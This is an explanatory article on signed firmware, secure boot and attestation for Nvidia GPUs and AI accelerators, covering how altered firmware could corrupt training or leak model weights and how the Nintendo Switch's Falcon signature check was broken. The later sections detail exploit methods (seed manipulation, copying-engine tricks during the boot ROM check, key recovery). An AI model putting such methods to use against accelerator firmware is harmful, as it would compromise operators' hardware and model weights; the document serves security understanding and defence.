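# Code signing, secure boot and attestation for GPU and AI accelerator firmware

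## What accelerator firmware does and how it can be checked

Firmware is low-level software that runs on a device's own small processors, below the operating system and the driver (the program the operating system uses to control the device). Graphics processing units (GPUs) and other AI accelerators contain a lot of it. Code signing lets a chip check whether firmware came from the vendor. Secure boot allows firmware to run only if it passes that check. Attestation gives someone outside the machine a signed report of which firmware the chip started.

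Accelerator firmware needs to be checked because it runs beneath everything a server's owner normally inspects. Antivirus tools, logging software and the training program run on the server's main processor (the CPU), and most of what they record about the accelerator comes from its own driver and firmware. Someone who controlled the firmware could therefore corrupt a training run or copy the model while the monitoring tools showed a healthy machine.

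### Where the firmware sits and what it controls

Nvidia's GPUs are the best example to work through, partly because Linux developers have written down much of what they know about them while building an open driver. The developers mostly describe Ampere, a generation Nvidia launched in 2020, and warn that details change from one generation to the next.

Some of the firmware, called the VBIOS, is stored in a memory chip on the graphics board. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page describes it as a series of images stored end to end. One Ampere GPU has four images: one for old-style PC start-up, one for modern start-up that contains a display driver, and two of secure firmware. After a reset, read-only code in the GPU reads the VBIOS and uses it to start the GPU's internal controllers before the operating system loads a driver.

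Those controllers are small processors with jobs such as power management and security. Nvidia calls their programs microcode, or ucode. Many of the controllers belong to a family named Falcon. Each Falcon has a small engine that copies data between the Falcon's own memory, the GPU's memory and the server's main memory. A Falcon's most privileged programs can access "pretty much everything on the chip", according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page.

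The driver loads the rest of the firmware from the server's disk each time it starts. The main example is the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), the GPU's internal management processor. According to the *GSP Firmware* chapter of Nvidia's driver manual, these files ship with the driver, and GPUs from the Turing generation onward use them by default. The GSP then takes over initialization and management work that the driver used to do on the CPU.

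Together, these programs control the GPU's basic physical behaviour. The start-up sequence sets the memory controller's timings, brings up power in the right order, configures the clocks and manages heat. Most of the GPU is unusable until the sequence finishes, and it has to run again when the machine wakes from sleep, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* page.

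Error reporting matters more for training. Bits in memory sometimes flip, and data-centre GPUs store extra check bits to catch this. According to Nvidia (2023), when an A100 or H100 GPU has an error too large to correct, the system normally stops only the affected program, takes that page of memory out of use, and swaps the faulty row for a spare at the next reset. It also records the repair in storage on the board. Operators can read the error counts through the driver or through a separate management connection that bypasses the operating system. Nvidia assigns the recovery steps to the driver and the hardware, but the GSP has taken over much of the driver's management work, so firmware probably handles part of what operators see.

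### What altered firmware could do to a training run

The closest evidence on corrupted results comes from accidental faults. Some chips compute wrong answers without raising any error, a failure called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud provider's tests had rejected for this reason. It compared identical models trained on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the instruction order, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

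In one part of the computation, the share of wrong values ranged from zero on some servers to about 3% on the worst, and some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Yet the error in the gradient (the correction that each training step applies to the model's weights) never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's true size. Over a longer stretch of pretraining, the loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed close to that of the healthy run, while the weights drifted away from the healthy run's weights. During fine-tuning, however, some servers produced sudden spikes in the loss, which ruined the model in a few cases.

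Ma and colleagues cite two reports of silent corruption in real training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe the same range of outcomes, from what looks like harmless numerical noise to divergence. Their remedy is to flag suspicious weight updates and recompute the latest step.

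Unlike a random fault, an attacker could choose which part of the computation to corrupt. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the location matters. They trained two small models of about 130 million parameters and, in 1% of the steps, flipped bits in 100,000 values at one chosen point. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier words to attend to, barely moved the loss when they occurred but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors at most other points in the forward computation caused a bigger jump in the loss that then faded, so someone monitoring the loss would notice these but could miss the more harmful errors in the queries and keys.

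Xia and colleagues protect the vulnerable step by running it twice and comparing the results, since a passing fault is very unlikely to cause the same error both times. Malicious firmware could produce matching errors, so defences built for accidents may not work against it. All of these studies concern errors that degrade a model, but steering a model toward a chosen behaviour from firmware looks much harder, because firmware handles raw memory and has no ready record of which numbers belong to which layer.

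Hiding errors is the simpler attack. Operators remove GPUs from service based on their error counts. Nvidia's diagnostic tool, for example, applies a threshold of four uncorrectable errors in the chip's fast internal memory. Firmware that under-reported errors would keep a failing chip in the cluster or hide corruption that the firmware itself had caused.

Firmware could leak model weights because they are unencrypted in the GPU's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's security design, points out that the GPU can only compute on plaintext, however the data was protected on its way there. Privileged firmware with a copying engine could therefore read the weights. It would still have to send them out through the server and its network, where hundreds of gigabytes of unexplained traffic might attract attention.

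On an ordinary server, an administrator can reach that data anyway, so an attacker with administrator access gains mainly stealth and persistence by compromising the firmware. Under confidential computing, however, hardware isolates a workload so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it, and the firmware is part of that barrier. Gu and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who controls the whole host and can rewrite the VBIOS, update other firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another or remove it from its slot.

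### Hashes, signatures and fuses

Vendors keep most of their firmware closed, so users can rarely read it. The checks therefore use a few cryptographic tools to establish where an image came from and whether it has changed.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length value, *h* = H(*file*). Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same value. A hash on its own shows whether a file matches an expected value, but not who made the file.

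A public-key signature adds that. The vendor uses its private key to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*private key*, *h*). Anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(*public key*, *h*, *s*) and get a yes or no. The public key can't be used to make signatures, so the vendor can put it in every chip it sells.

A shared-secret authentication code resembles a digital signature, but the same secret key both creates and checks it, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. This is acceptable between two parties who trust each other. Nvidia uses such a code, the "AuthTag", to detect tampering with encrypted messages between CPU and GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls the AuthTag a digital signature, but both ends hold the same key. Using a shared secret to authenticate firmware is riskier because, if every chip of a model contained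 the same secret, a person who extracted it from one chip could forge images for all of them.

The chip also needs to store a key where software can't overwrite it. It does this with fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can unset. A fuse can hold the vendor's public key (or its hash), a secret that identifies the chip, or a minimum firmware version that can only go up. Gu and colleagues report that each H100 has a unique identity key in its fuses, which a single security processor inside the GPU can read.

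### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot must start from a root of trust, a component that nothing else has checked. In most chips this is the boot ROM, a small program fixed in the silicon at manufacture. The boot ROM runs first. It hashes the next program, verifies the signature, and starts the program only if the signature is valid. That program then checks the one after it in the same way. Attackers cannot change the boot ROM, but the vendor cannot repair it either.

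Nertney and Mandakolathur write that secure boot on Nvidia's GPUs, together with hardware that blocks changes after loading, ensures that the GPU runs "only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". Both adjectives describe the firmware image when it is loaded, and authenticated firmware can still contain a bug.

Measured boot records each program that runs during startup but does not stop bad programs from running. Each program hashes the next one before it starts and combines the hash with the value in a protected register. In a common scheme, the new value is H(*old value*, *hash of next program*), so the final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A bad program cannot erase the entry made before it started.

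Attestation turns that record into evidence for someone else, called the verifier. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The device signs its measurements together with the nonce, using a private key that traces back to the identity in its fuses.
3. The verifier checks that the vendor vouches for that key, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurements match the hashes that the vendor has published as correct (the reference measurements).

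The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could save a report from the original firmware, install altered firmware, and then answer every later request with the saved report.

NIST, the US standards agency, sorts firmware defences into protection against unauthorized changes, detection of changes that happen anyway, and recovery afterwards. Secure boot is a form of protection, while measured boot and attestation are forms of detection. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe attestation as "trust but verify", because after start-up the host's security still rests on the assumption that the hardware vendors did their job, and the attestation report is a way to confirm it.

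### A toy example

Suppose a chip accepts only signed images of version 6 or later. Its boot ROM checks the signature against the vendor's public key, and its fuses store the minimum version, 6. The vendor's current release is also version 6. An attacker with full control of the server tries to load four images.

| Image | Valid signature? | Version 6 or later? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 6 with a few bytes changed | No | Yes | Refused |
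| Version 5, exactly as the vendor released it | Yes | No | Refused |
| Version 6 as released, with a flaw nobody has reported | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Malicious image labelled version 6, signed with the vendor's key | Yes | Yes | Runs |

The first image fails because its hash no longer matches the signature. The second has a valid signature and is rejected only because of the version rule. Relabelling it as version 6 wouldn't help the attacker, because the vendor's signature also covers the version number.

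The third image correctly passes every test. The attacker takes control later, by giving the running program input that it mishandles. Attestation doesn't help much here because the measurement was taken before the takeover, so the report still matches the vendor's published hash.

Attestation can catch the fourth image, which secure boot would accept because its signature is valid. The image's hash appears on no published list, so a verifier who checks the hash against those lists would notice. This works only if the attacker doesn't also control the list. A thief with a stolen key might not control it, but the vendor or an insider with wide enough access would.

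If the vendor discovers the flaw and releases version 7, the attacker can still reinstall the flawed version on an updated chip until someone raises the minimum version recorded in the chip's fuses from 6 to 7. Vendors have a reason to hesitate, because a customer who has problems with version 7 can then never go back to version 6.

### Six routes of tampering

The attacker in the toy example had complete control of the server and no other advantage. Real attackers vary in the access they have, and each route below requires a different kind.

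1. **Rewriting the board's flash.** The attacker writes a new VBIOS to the memory chip on the board. This takes administrator rights on the server, or control of its baseboard management controller, a second small computer on the motherboard through which technicians manage the machine remotely and update firmware. Attackers do go after these controllers: Cybersecurity News notes that the US agency CISA has put CVE-2024-54085, a login bypass in widely used controller software, on its list of flaws known to be under attack.
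2. **Altering an image the driver loads.** The GSP firmware is a file on the server's disk, so an administrator can replace it without touching the board. The GPU's signature check has to catch the change at load time.
3. **Rollback.** The attacker reinstalls an older version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Only a minimum version that the attacker cannot lower prevents this.
4. **Exploiting a flaw in signed firmware.** The attacker leaves the image alone and takes over the program while it runs. This needs a bug and a way to send input to it.
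5. **Abuse of the signing key.** A thief, a corrupt employee or a government with legal power over the vendor gets malicious code signed. To the chip, such an image is indistinguishable from a real update.
6. **Physical replacement or probing.** Somebody swaps the card, perhaps during shipping, or attaches equipment to its wiring. Nertney and Mandakolathur aim to stop basic versions of this, such as devices that listen on the connection between CPU and GPU, and place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues give an example of the latter: opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, at a high risk of destroying the chip.

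The routes combine. A rollback is usually just the first step towards exploiting the old flaw.

### The hard-disk precedent

Attackers with the resources of a state have already put implants into device firmware. *Equation Group* (2015), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky on a hacking group active since at least 2001, describes two modules that rewrite hard disk firmware. If their timestamps are genuine, the modules date from 2010 and 2013. The earlier one worked on six categories of drive and the later one on twelve, from manufacturers including Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. The new firmware remained after the disk was reformatted and the operating system reinstalled, and it opened a hidden storage area on the drive.

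The group's identity has not been officially established. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* entry, it is widely believed to have been state-sponsored, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) is usually suspected. The digital-rights organization EFF cited a Reuters story in which an anonymous former NSA employee attributed the malware to the agency.

The implant was so hard to find because most drives had a command for writing firmware but none for reading it back, according to a Kaspersky press release (2015). A post on the company's blog added that any check of the firmware had to go through the firmware itself, so the result proved nothing, and advised buying a new drive as the cheaper course. The researchers didn't know what the altered firmware did beyond providing the hidden storage. Measured boot and attestation address the problem of firmware checking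 itself, because the measurement comes from a component that ran before the suspect program and that the suspect program can't rewrite.

The same group used other routes from the list above on ordinary computers. It loaded a legitimate signed driver with a known flaw to get into the Windows kernel. Researchers had found the flaw in 2009, and Kaspersky noted in 2015 that nobody had yet revoked the signature. The group also tampered with goods in transit. Some participants in a scientific conference in Houston received a CD of the proceedings by post that contained malware.

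Kaspersky found only a few victims of the disk modules, compared with more than 500 for all the group's tools. It expected such attacks to stay rare because every drive model needs its own firmware. Kaspersky estimated that developing it takes months, millions in investment, and internal manufacturer documents that are nearly impossible to get. That argument is weaker for AI training. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs of one type, so a single altered firmware image could in principle fit all of them, and a few million is little compared with the value of a frontier model's weights. After the disk findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green listed the devices to worry about next, starting with GPUs.

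No public case of malicious GPU firmware in a training cluster appears to exist as of December 2026. This is only slightly reassuring, because few operators outside the vendors could recognize such firmware, and a company that found it might well keep quiet. The older of the two hard-disk modules had probably existed for about five years before the public heard of it.

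## Nvidia's signed firmware from Maxwell to Ampere

Nvidia began requiring signatures on GPU firmware in 2014, with its second-generation Maxwell chips, and kept the same basic scheme until Hopper arrived in 2022. The signature checks run on the Falcon controllers, which predate the requirement by about seven years. Press accounts often treat the controllers and the signature requirement as a single invention that came with Maxwell.

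### From video decoding to signed firmware

According to envytools, a project that documents Nvidia hardware by reverse engineering, the first Falcon appeared in G98, a 2007 graphics chip, where it ran the video decoder. Nvidia then reused the design wherever a GPU needed a small processor. Some Falcons have a unit for AES, a standard encryption method. G98 already had one in a dedicated security engine, years before Nvidia used such hardware to restrict firmware. envytools' *PSEC* lists a newer version of that engine returning with the first Maxwell chips.

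The restriction became public on September 26, 2014, in an email to the developers of nouveau, the open-source Linux driver for Nvidia cards. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Andy Ritger (2014) told them that certain functions of Maxwell chips would be available only to Falcon firmware signed by Nvidia. The list of restricted functions was short, but he expected it to grow, and he suspected that this would "not be the most popular decision".

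The first Maxwell chips were still fairly open. The nouveau developer Karol Herbst (2016) reported working fan control on them but not on the second generation, Maxwell 2, which required a signed program for the controller that runs the fan. In his 2022 conference talk *nouveau*, Dave Airlie also dates signed firmware from Maxwell 2.

Nvidia started enforcing signatures on the VBIOS with the same chips, sold as the GeForce 900 series. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* attributes the decision to counterfeiting, because sellers could rewrite the VBIOS of a cheap card to make it identify itself as an expensive one. Most fake cards disappeared after the change, but overclockers could no longer modify the firmware on their own cards.

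### The three security modes

A Maxwell-era Falcon will run an unsigned program, but without privileges, so the program can reach less of the chip than a signed one can. *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (2021) is the most detailed public account of this design. It was written by hexkyz and SciresM, two hobbyists who studied the Falcon in the Nintendo Switch's Nvidia chip and eventually broke its signature check.

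| Mode | What a program can reach | How a program gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Non-secure | The controller's ordinary functions, with no special privileges | The main processor loads and starts it |
| Light-secure | Some protected functions, with special rights to memory outside the controller | Only through heavy-secure code |
| Heavy-secure | Nearly everything on the chip | The hardware checks Nvidia's signature |

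To enter heavy-secure mode on these older chips, the main processor first loads an ordinary program into the Falcon and starts it. That program copies the privileged program into memory marked as secure, puts the signature in a special register and jumps to the new code. The jump triggers a hidden read-only program, which blocks outside access to the Falcon's memory and then checks the signature. Blocking access first prevents an attacker from swapping the code between the check and the start. If the signature is valid, the new code runs with full privileges until it gives them up.

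On the older chips, a program first enters heavy-secure mode and then drops to light-secure mode. On Ampere, according to the Linux kernel documentation, heavy-secure code on one controller can check a light-secure program and start it on another controller. The main processor normally can't load light-secure code itself.

Public descriptions of non-secure mode contradict each other. According to the kernel documentation, non-secure programs are typically signed and, like light-secure programs, are loaded by heavy-secure code. A comment in the same driver's source code (*falcon.rs*, in Debian Sources) describes the mode as running unsigned code without privileges. The comment matches what hexkyz and SciresM found on real hardware, so the documentation may be describing how Nvidia's own programs usually load.

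The cryptography also changed between Maxwell and Ampere. In the Switch's chip, the signature is only 16 bytes long, and the hardware that checks it supports no encryption method except AES, which encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. The "signature" is therefore an authentication code based on a shared secret. Every chip of a model presumably holds the same secret, since a signed program has to work on all of them.

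By Ampere, Nvidia had moved to 3,072-bit (384-byte) RSA signatures, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. RSA is a public-key method, so an Ampere chip needs only the public key to check the signatures.

### How an Ampere GPU starts

An Ampere GPU goes through one round of checks before the driver loads and another afterwards. The kernel developers describe the following order:

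1. After a reset, read-only code in the GPU reads the VBIOS and gets the controllers going. A program from the VBIOS named FWSEC (short for "firmware security") starts on the GSP in heavy-secure mode.
2. FWSEC checks and starts programs on other controllers. One of them, devinit, runs on the power-management controller in light-secure mode and does the basic hardware set-up.
3. FWSEC clears the GPU's memory, so that the check bits for catching memory errors start out correct. It also signals that the set-up is complete. The driver cannot read this signal until FWSEC lowers the privilege level that protects it.
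4. The driver loads, extracts FWSEC from the VBIOS and runs it again on the GSP with a different command. FWSEC now sets aside a write-protected region in the GPU's memory and puts power-management data there. Only heavy-secure code can access the region.
5. The driver passes a program named Booter to SEC2, one of the GPU's security controllers. SEC2's boot ROM verifies the signature and runs Booter in heavy-secure mode.
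6. Booter verifies GSP-RM, the main management firmware, and starts it on the GSP in light-secure mode.

The driver plays a large part in the last three steps, but an attacker with administrator rights can replace it. The scheme tolerates a hostile driver because the driver only delivers the programs. The boot ROM would reject an altered Booter, and Booter would reject an altered GSP-RM. A hostile driver can still prevent the GPU from starting, but an administrator could also do that by switching off the server.

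The driver also makes some of its own checks. For example, after running FWSEC in step 4, the code in Debian Sources' *boot.rs* confirms that the protected region exists. These checks can catch faults, but they don't protect against someone who controls the driver.

Only heavy-secure code can start light-secure code, which causes a problem at the end of the sequence. After Booter finishes, SEC2 needs a different program for normal operation, and this program must run in light-secure mode. The main processor is not allowed to load it, and neither is GSP-RM, which has only light-secure privileges. The GSP therefore briefly stops running GSP-RM and runs a heavy-secure program that the driver supplies. That program loads the light-secure program onto SEC2, and the GSP then returns to GSP-RM.

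All this makes for a complicated start. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs hand most of the work to a dedicated security processor, the FSP.

### What the board stores and what the driver supplies

The VBIOS on the board contains only the programs for the early part of the sequence. Booter and GSP-RM come from the server's disk. According to Nvidia's driver manual, each GSP-RM file covers one or more whole GPU architectures.

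| Program | Where it is kept | What checks it at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| FWSEC | VBIOS, on the board | Boot ROM of the GSP |
| devinit | VBIOS, on the board | FWSEC |
| Booter | Server's disk | Boot ROM of SEC2 |
| GSP-RM | Server's disk | Booter |

These checks run at every start, and a separate check runs during flashing, when somebody writes a new image to the board. A notice from Nvidia to buyers of its Ampere data-centre boards and Lenovo Press's guide to the A100 both list "Secure Firmware Update" and "Secure Boot" as two features. The notice also mentions rollback protection and an option to disable "in-band" updates, which arrive through the server's ordinary connection to the GPU.

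The flashing check can block a bad image only if it arrives through the official update process. Somebody who removed the card and wrote to its memory chip with external equipment would avoid that check. The start-up checks would still apply, but it is less clear how much they cover. The kernel developers document signatures on individual programs in the VBIOS but don't describe one over the whole image, so the settings stored next to those programs may have weaker protection.

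Programs from the server's disk never go through flashing, so on the GPU's side only the check at start-up protects them.

Start-up checks alone also give the owner no evidence of what ran. Some Ampere boards had a second security chip outside the GPU, the CEC1712, which added firmware attestation and the ability to revoke keys. During a severe shortage of these chips, Nvidia also offered its boards without them, expecting the root of trust inside the GPU to be enough for most customers. Boards without the CEC1712 still had secure boot, but they couldn't provide a signed report of their firmware.

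### Version numbers in the fuses

Rollback protection relies on version numbers in the chip's fuses. Nvidia engineer Alexandre Courbot (2025), in *process Booter and patch its signature*, a proposed addition to the Linux kernel, shows how a driver deals with them. A Booter file can contain several signatures for the same program, and the driver has to pick the one that suits the chip. It reads the version from the fuses and calculates

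*position in the list* = *firmware's version* − *chip's fuse version*

Suppose the firmware's version is 3. On a chip whose fuses hold version 3, the result is 0 and the driver takes the first signature. On a chip at version 1, the result is 2 and it takes the third. On a chip at version 4, the result would be negative, so the driver reports an error and stops. (A fuse value of zero is a special case, for which the driver takes the last signature in the list.)

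An attacker could edit the driver to ignore the error, so the protection only works if the boot ROM also compares the versions or if each signature is valid for only one fuse version. Courbot's code doesn't show which of these Nvidia uses.

The driver looks up the fuse version using an identifier for the program and controller, so Nvidia can probably retire a flawed version of Booter without affecting the other firmware.

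### What signed firmware cost nouveau

The nouveau project began in 2007. Its developers reverse-engineered Nvidia's chips, and on older cards they could write their own firmware when they needed it. With Maxwell 2, they needed signed firmware that only Nvidia could produce.

After a wait of about 17 months, *Signed firmware for NVIDIA Maxwell 2 GPUs* (Courbot, 2016) submitted the first signed files on February 23, 2016, to the collection of firmware that Linux distributions share. The files made 3D acceleration possible on the GeForce 900 series with an open driver, but they did not allow the driver to change the card's clock speeds, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git* reported.

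This was a serious limitation because a graphics card starts at a low clock speed, and its driver has to raise it when there is work to do, which developers call reclocking. Without reclocking, cards under nouveau stayed at their start-up speeds, which are "usually very low", according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*.

Nouveau lacked signed firmware for the power-management controller. That controller also runs the fan, so forcing a higher clock speed by some other route could overheat the card. Nouveau's status page advises anyone reclocking a Maxwell 2 card to use a fan that the GPU doesn't control.

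Airlie, who maintains the Linux kernel's graphics code, described the wider damage to nouveau in 2022. Supporting the signed start-up sequence took a lot of time. The firmware Nvidia made specially for nouveau diverged from the versions in its own driver, and only Nvidia could really debug it when something went wrong. The project was down to one full-time developer. The lack of reclocking also made other work hard to justify, since there was little point in optimizing a driver for a card stuck at a fraction of its speed.

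In 2014, Ritger warned that Nvidia's firmware engineers assumed their programs would change together with Nvidia's own driver, so they did not promise that new versions would work with older software. In 2022, Airlie still listed the lack of a stable firmware interface as a problem.

GSP firmware offered a solution for newer cards. In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its own kernel driver. According to Airlie, it could do so because it had moved the "secrets" into the GSP firmware, so the code left in the driver was no longer sensitive. In *Why the open source driver release from NVIDIA is so important* (GNOME Blogs, 2022), Christian Schaller of Red Hat called nouveau "severely hampered" by its inability to reclock and hoped that the open and proprietary drivers could eventually use the same firmware.

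Nouveau gained support for GSP firmware on Turing and newer GPUs in Linux 6.7, as Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* reported in 2023. With this support, Nvidia's signed firmware on the GSP manages the clocks, so nouveau no longer has to. In June 2025 the developer Mel Henning judged this route much faster than the old one on Turing and Ampere, and better tested. Ben Skeggs, who had maintained nouveau for years at Red Hat and by then worked for Nvidia, had no objection to making it the default (Skeggs, 2025, *Set DRM_NOUVEAU_GSP_DEFAULT to default y*).

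This did not help owners of Maxwell 2, Pascal and Volta cards. Nouveau's status page still lists reclocking as "TODO" for all three, and Nvidia states that its open kernel driver cannot support GPUs older than Turing.

The compromise left the signature rule intact. Nvidia opened the driver by moving more of its work into closed firmware, which owners still can't read or replace. An open driver makes it easier for the operator of a training cluster to inspect what runs on the CPU, but it doesn't reduce the amount of GPU code the operator has to trust, and probably increases it.

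### Which routes of tampering it was meant to block

The scheme largely treats the card's owner as the attacker. Counterfeiters, overclockers and people who copy films all have physical access to the hardware and full control of the computer. The Switch's chip has a security Falcon mainly to manage keys for HDCP, which protects video from copying by encrypting it on its way to the screen. An intruder with administrator rights on a training server has much the same powers, apart from physical access, so the protections Nvidia developed for consumer products are also useful against that intruder.

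Signature checking is clearly aimed at attackers who rewrite the board's flash or alter an image that the driver loads, which are two of the six routes. These attackers can change the firmware but can't produce a valid signature for it. The fuses address a third route, rollback, once Nvidia has raised the minimum version.

The three modes can only limit the damage from flaws in signed firmware. An attacker who took over GSP-RM would have light-secure privileges and couldn't directly access memory reserved for heavy-secure code. This may not help someone training a model much, because GSP-RM manages most of the GPU's normal operation.

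The design does not protect against abuse of the signing key. It also offers little protection against physical attacks, although a card tampered with in transit would still refuse unsigned programs. A flaw in heavy-secure code or in the signature check would be the most damaging, because no more privileged mode exists to contain it.

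## How Nvidia's Falcon signature check was broken, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 and 2019, people trying to run their own software on the Nintendo Switch found flaws in Nvidia's heavy-secure programs and then in the signature check. The console's main chip, Nvidia's Tegra X1, combines a CPU with a Maxwell GPU and contains several Falcon controllers. Nvidia later confirmed that its data-centre GPUs of the same era shared some of the flaws.

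### How a security controller became the target

Besides managing video-protection keys, the Switch's security Falcon computed a key, unique to each console, that the start-up software needed. At first nobody had much reason to attack the Falcon, because the researchers could run the signed program and read the key it produced.

Nintendo then lost control of the rest of the start-up sequence. The boot ROM of the Tegra's boot processor had a bug in its USB code, which several groups found independently before it became public in April 2018. Anyone holding the console could use the bug to take over the chip before the other protections switched on. According to Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a catalogue on a community wiki, only a new version of the chip fixed the bug. For consoles already sold, Nintendo issued an update that had the Falcon decrypt and check the next piece of start-up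 software. The Falcon could serve as a second root of trust because its secrets were still safe.

According to hexkyz and SciresM, the first attack to get past this update exploited the way the signed Falcon program inspected the rest of the chip before decrypting anything. The program read the chip's state through a memory-translation unit that outsiders could now control. The researchers built a replica of the expected state, and the program decrypted the software for them, so they did not have to break the signature check. A couple of months later, another update made the program bypass the translation unit.

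Any signed program on a hostile machine has this problem, because a signature protects the program's code but not the data it reads. After the second update, the researchers had to break the Falcon itself.

### A check built on a shared secret

The researchers eventually worked out how the Falcon computes the AES-based code that serves as its signature:

1. The boot ROM computes a digest of the program, which depends on its contents and on the address where it sits in memory.
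2. It encrypts a number called the seed with a secret from the fuses. The result is the signing key.
3. It encrypts the digest with the signing key. The result is the correct signature for that program.
4. It compares this with the signature that the caller supplied, and starts the program if they match.

In symbols, *signing key* = E(*secret*, *seed*) and *signature* = E(*signing key*, *digest*), where E stands for AES encryption.

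The third step is the weak point of the whole design. The chip calculates the correct signature for every program that anyone submits, including programs Nvidia has never seen, and its security depends on keeping the result hidden. A public-key check never has to calculate a signature. (AMD made a related cryptographic mistake with the microcode of its CPUs.)

The boot ROM left intermediate values in the encryption unit after the signature check, where a privileged program could access them. The hardware blocked direct reading of the most sensitive values, but the researchers found a way to test whether two hidden values were equal and used it to work out how the values were related.

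The digest was readable, but its formula was unknown. SciresM took the digest of an all-zero program and spent about an hour trying combinations of simple operations until one gave the same value. A second test program settled the remaining details. A sound design would remain secure even if its formula were published, but here the formula and the signing key were the only two things an attacker lacked.

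### Forged signatures

To see those leftover values, the researchers first needed control of a program Nvidia had signed. They found one in the Switch's start-up software, a small loader that ran in heavy-secure mode and had several flaws.

The loader tried to confirm that nobody had altered the unsigned program that ran before it. It calculated an authentication code for that program and compared it with a stored value, but then left the calculated code in ordinary memory. Anyone could therefore alter the program, let the loader calculate the matching code, and supply that code the next time. vbe0201 adds in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that the comparison stopped at the first mismatch, so its timing could reveal how much of a guess was right.

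The loader also relied on an unauthenticated length value. Oversized input could therefore overwrite return addresses, which determine where the loader continues after finishing a task. By controlling these addresses, the researchers could run fragments of the loader's signed code in an order Nvidia never intended. The signature remained valid because they hadn't changed the program.

Working with fragments is slow and limiting, so the researchers wanted to run complete programs of their own. They could do this because the seed let the caller influence the signing key. Nvidia's official programs all use a seed of zero, but the boot ROM accepted any value the caller supplied.

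This was exploitable because another feature of the chip could reveal the signing key for a seed other than Nvidia's. The feature gave each signed program its own private keys by combining a fuse secret with the running program's signature. It used the same calculation that produced the signing key, and a privileged program could read its output. From inside the flawed loader, the researchers obtained such a key and signed their own programs with it, and the chip ran them in heavy-secure mode.

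Either fixing the seed at zero or using separate secrets for the two features would have prevented this. According to Switchbrew, two groups discovered the method independently in late 2018 or early 2019.

The forged programs had different signatures from Nintendo's programs, so the feature that derived private keys gave them different keys. This mattered a great deal on a console, because the researchers wanted the keys that Nintendo's programs received. It would matter much less on a GPU holding model weights, because a forged program in heavy-secure mode could read the weights without any of the vendor's keys.

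The researchers got around this limit for some programs. The caller specified whether a program was encrypted, but the signature didn't cover that setting. If the setting was wrong, the program still passed the signature check but then became scrambled instructions. Occasionally, these led to code the researchers had prepared, while the chip still treated the original program as the one running. SciresM and a collaborator found this method less than 24 hours before Nintendo released version 7.0.0 of its system software, and used it to extract that version's new keys.

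### Old programs that stay valid

Forging needed only one flawed signed program. According to Switchbrew, nobody can revoke signed Falcon code on the Tegra X1 without revising the hardware, so even if Nvidia repaired the loader, an attacker could always bring the flawed copy back.

vbe0201 thinks this is why the loader was never properly repaired. The improved version would have protected nobody, because an attacker could run the old loader together with the old key-generating program and receive the same keys. The key-generating program was also hard to replace. Its keys depended on its signature, so any change to the code would have changed the keys that the rest of the console relied on.

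Without revocation, attackers can use a single flawed signed program for as long as the chip is in service. A GPU vendor signs new firmware for years, and old driver packages are easy to find, so an attacker can search all of them for a serious flaw. The version numbers in Ampere's fuses address this problem.

### The attack on the boot ROM

By early 2019 the researchers had most of what they wanted, and most of them stopped. hexkyz and SciresM worried that a future update might fix the flaws they had used, so they decided to work together on the boot ROM, which no update could change.

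The Falcon can run the code in its boot ROM, but no known mechanism can copy that code out. The boot ROM's weakness was that it kept its temporary data in the Falcon's ordinary data memory, in a place the caller could choose.

The hardware blocks the main processor from that memory during the check, but it did not stop the Falcon's own copying engine, which moves data in the background. Copies that the researchers had requested beforehand could therefore run during the check. Some captured snapshots of the boot ROM's temporary data, and others overwrote it.

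To use this, they had to work out what the hidden code did. They compared thousands of snapshots and used debugging features that still leaked a little information in secure mode. Most of the rest was trial and error, including two and a half weeks of automated tests that ran about six hours a day. Eventually they could make the boot ROM finish its check normally while recording a signature of their choice.

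This removed the limit on forged programs, which could now take on the identity of any program Nvidia had signed and derive the same private keys. The two researchers also recovered the security Falcon's official signing key, which comes from Nvidia's own seed. They then repeated the attack on the GPU's power-management controller and recovered its signing key, which was different.

Anyone with an official key can produce the same signatures as Nvidia, without needing a flawed program. This has the same effect as stealing the signing key from the vendor, but the attacker only has to buy one of the vendor's products. When Nintendo's version 8.1.0 fixed every software flaw the pair knew of, they used the boot ROM attack to extract its new keys as well.

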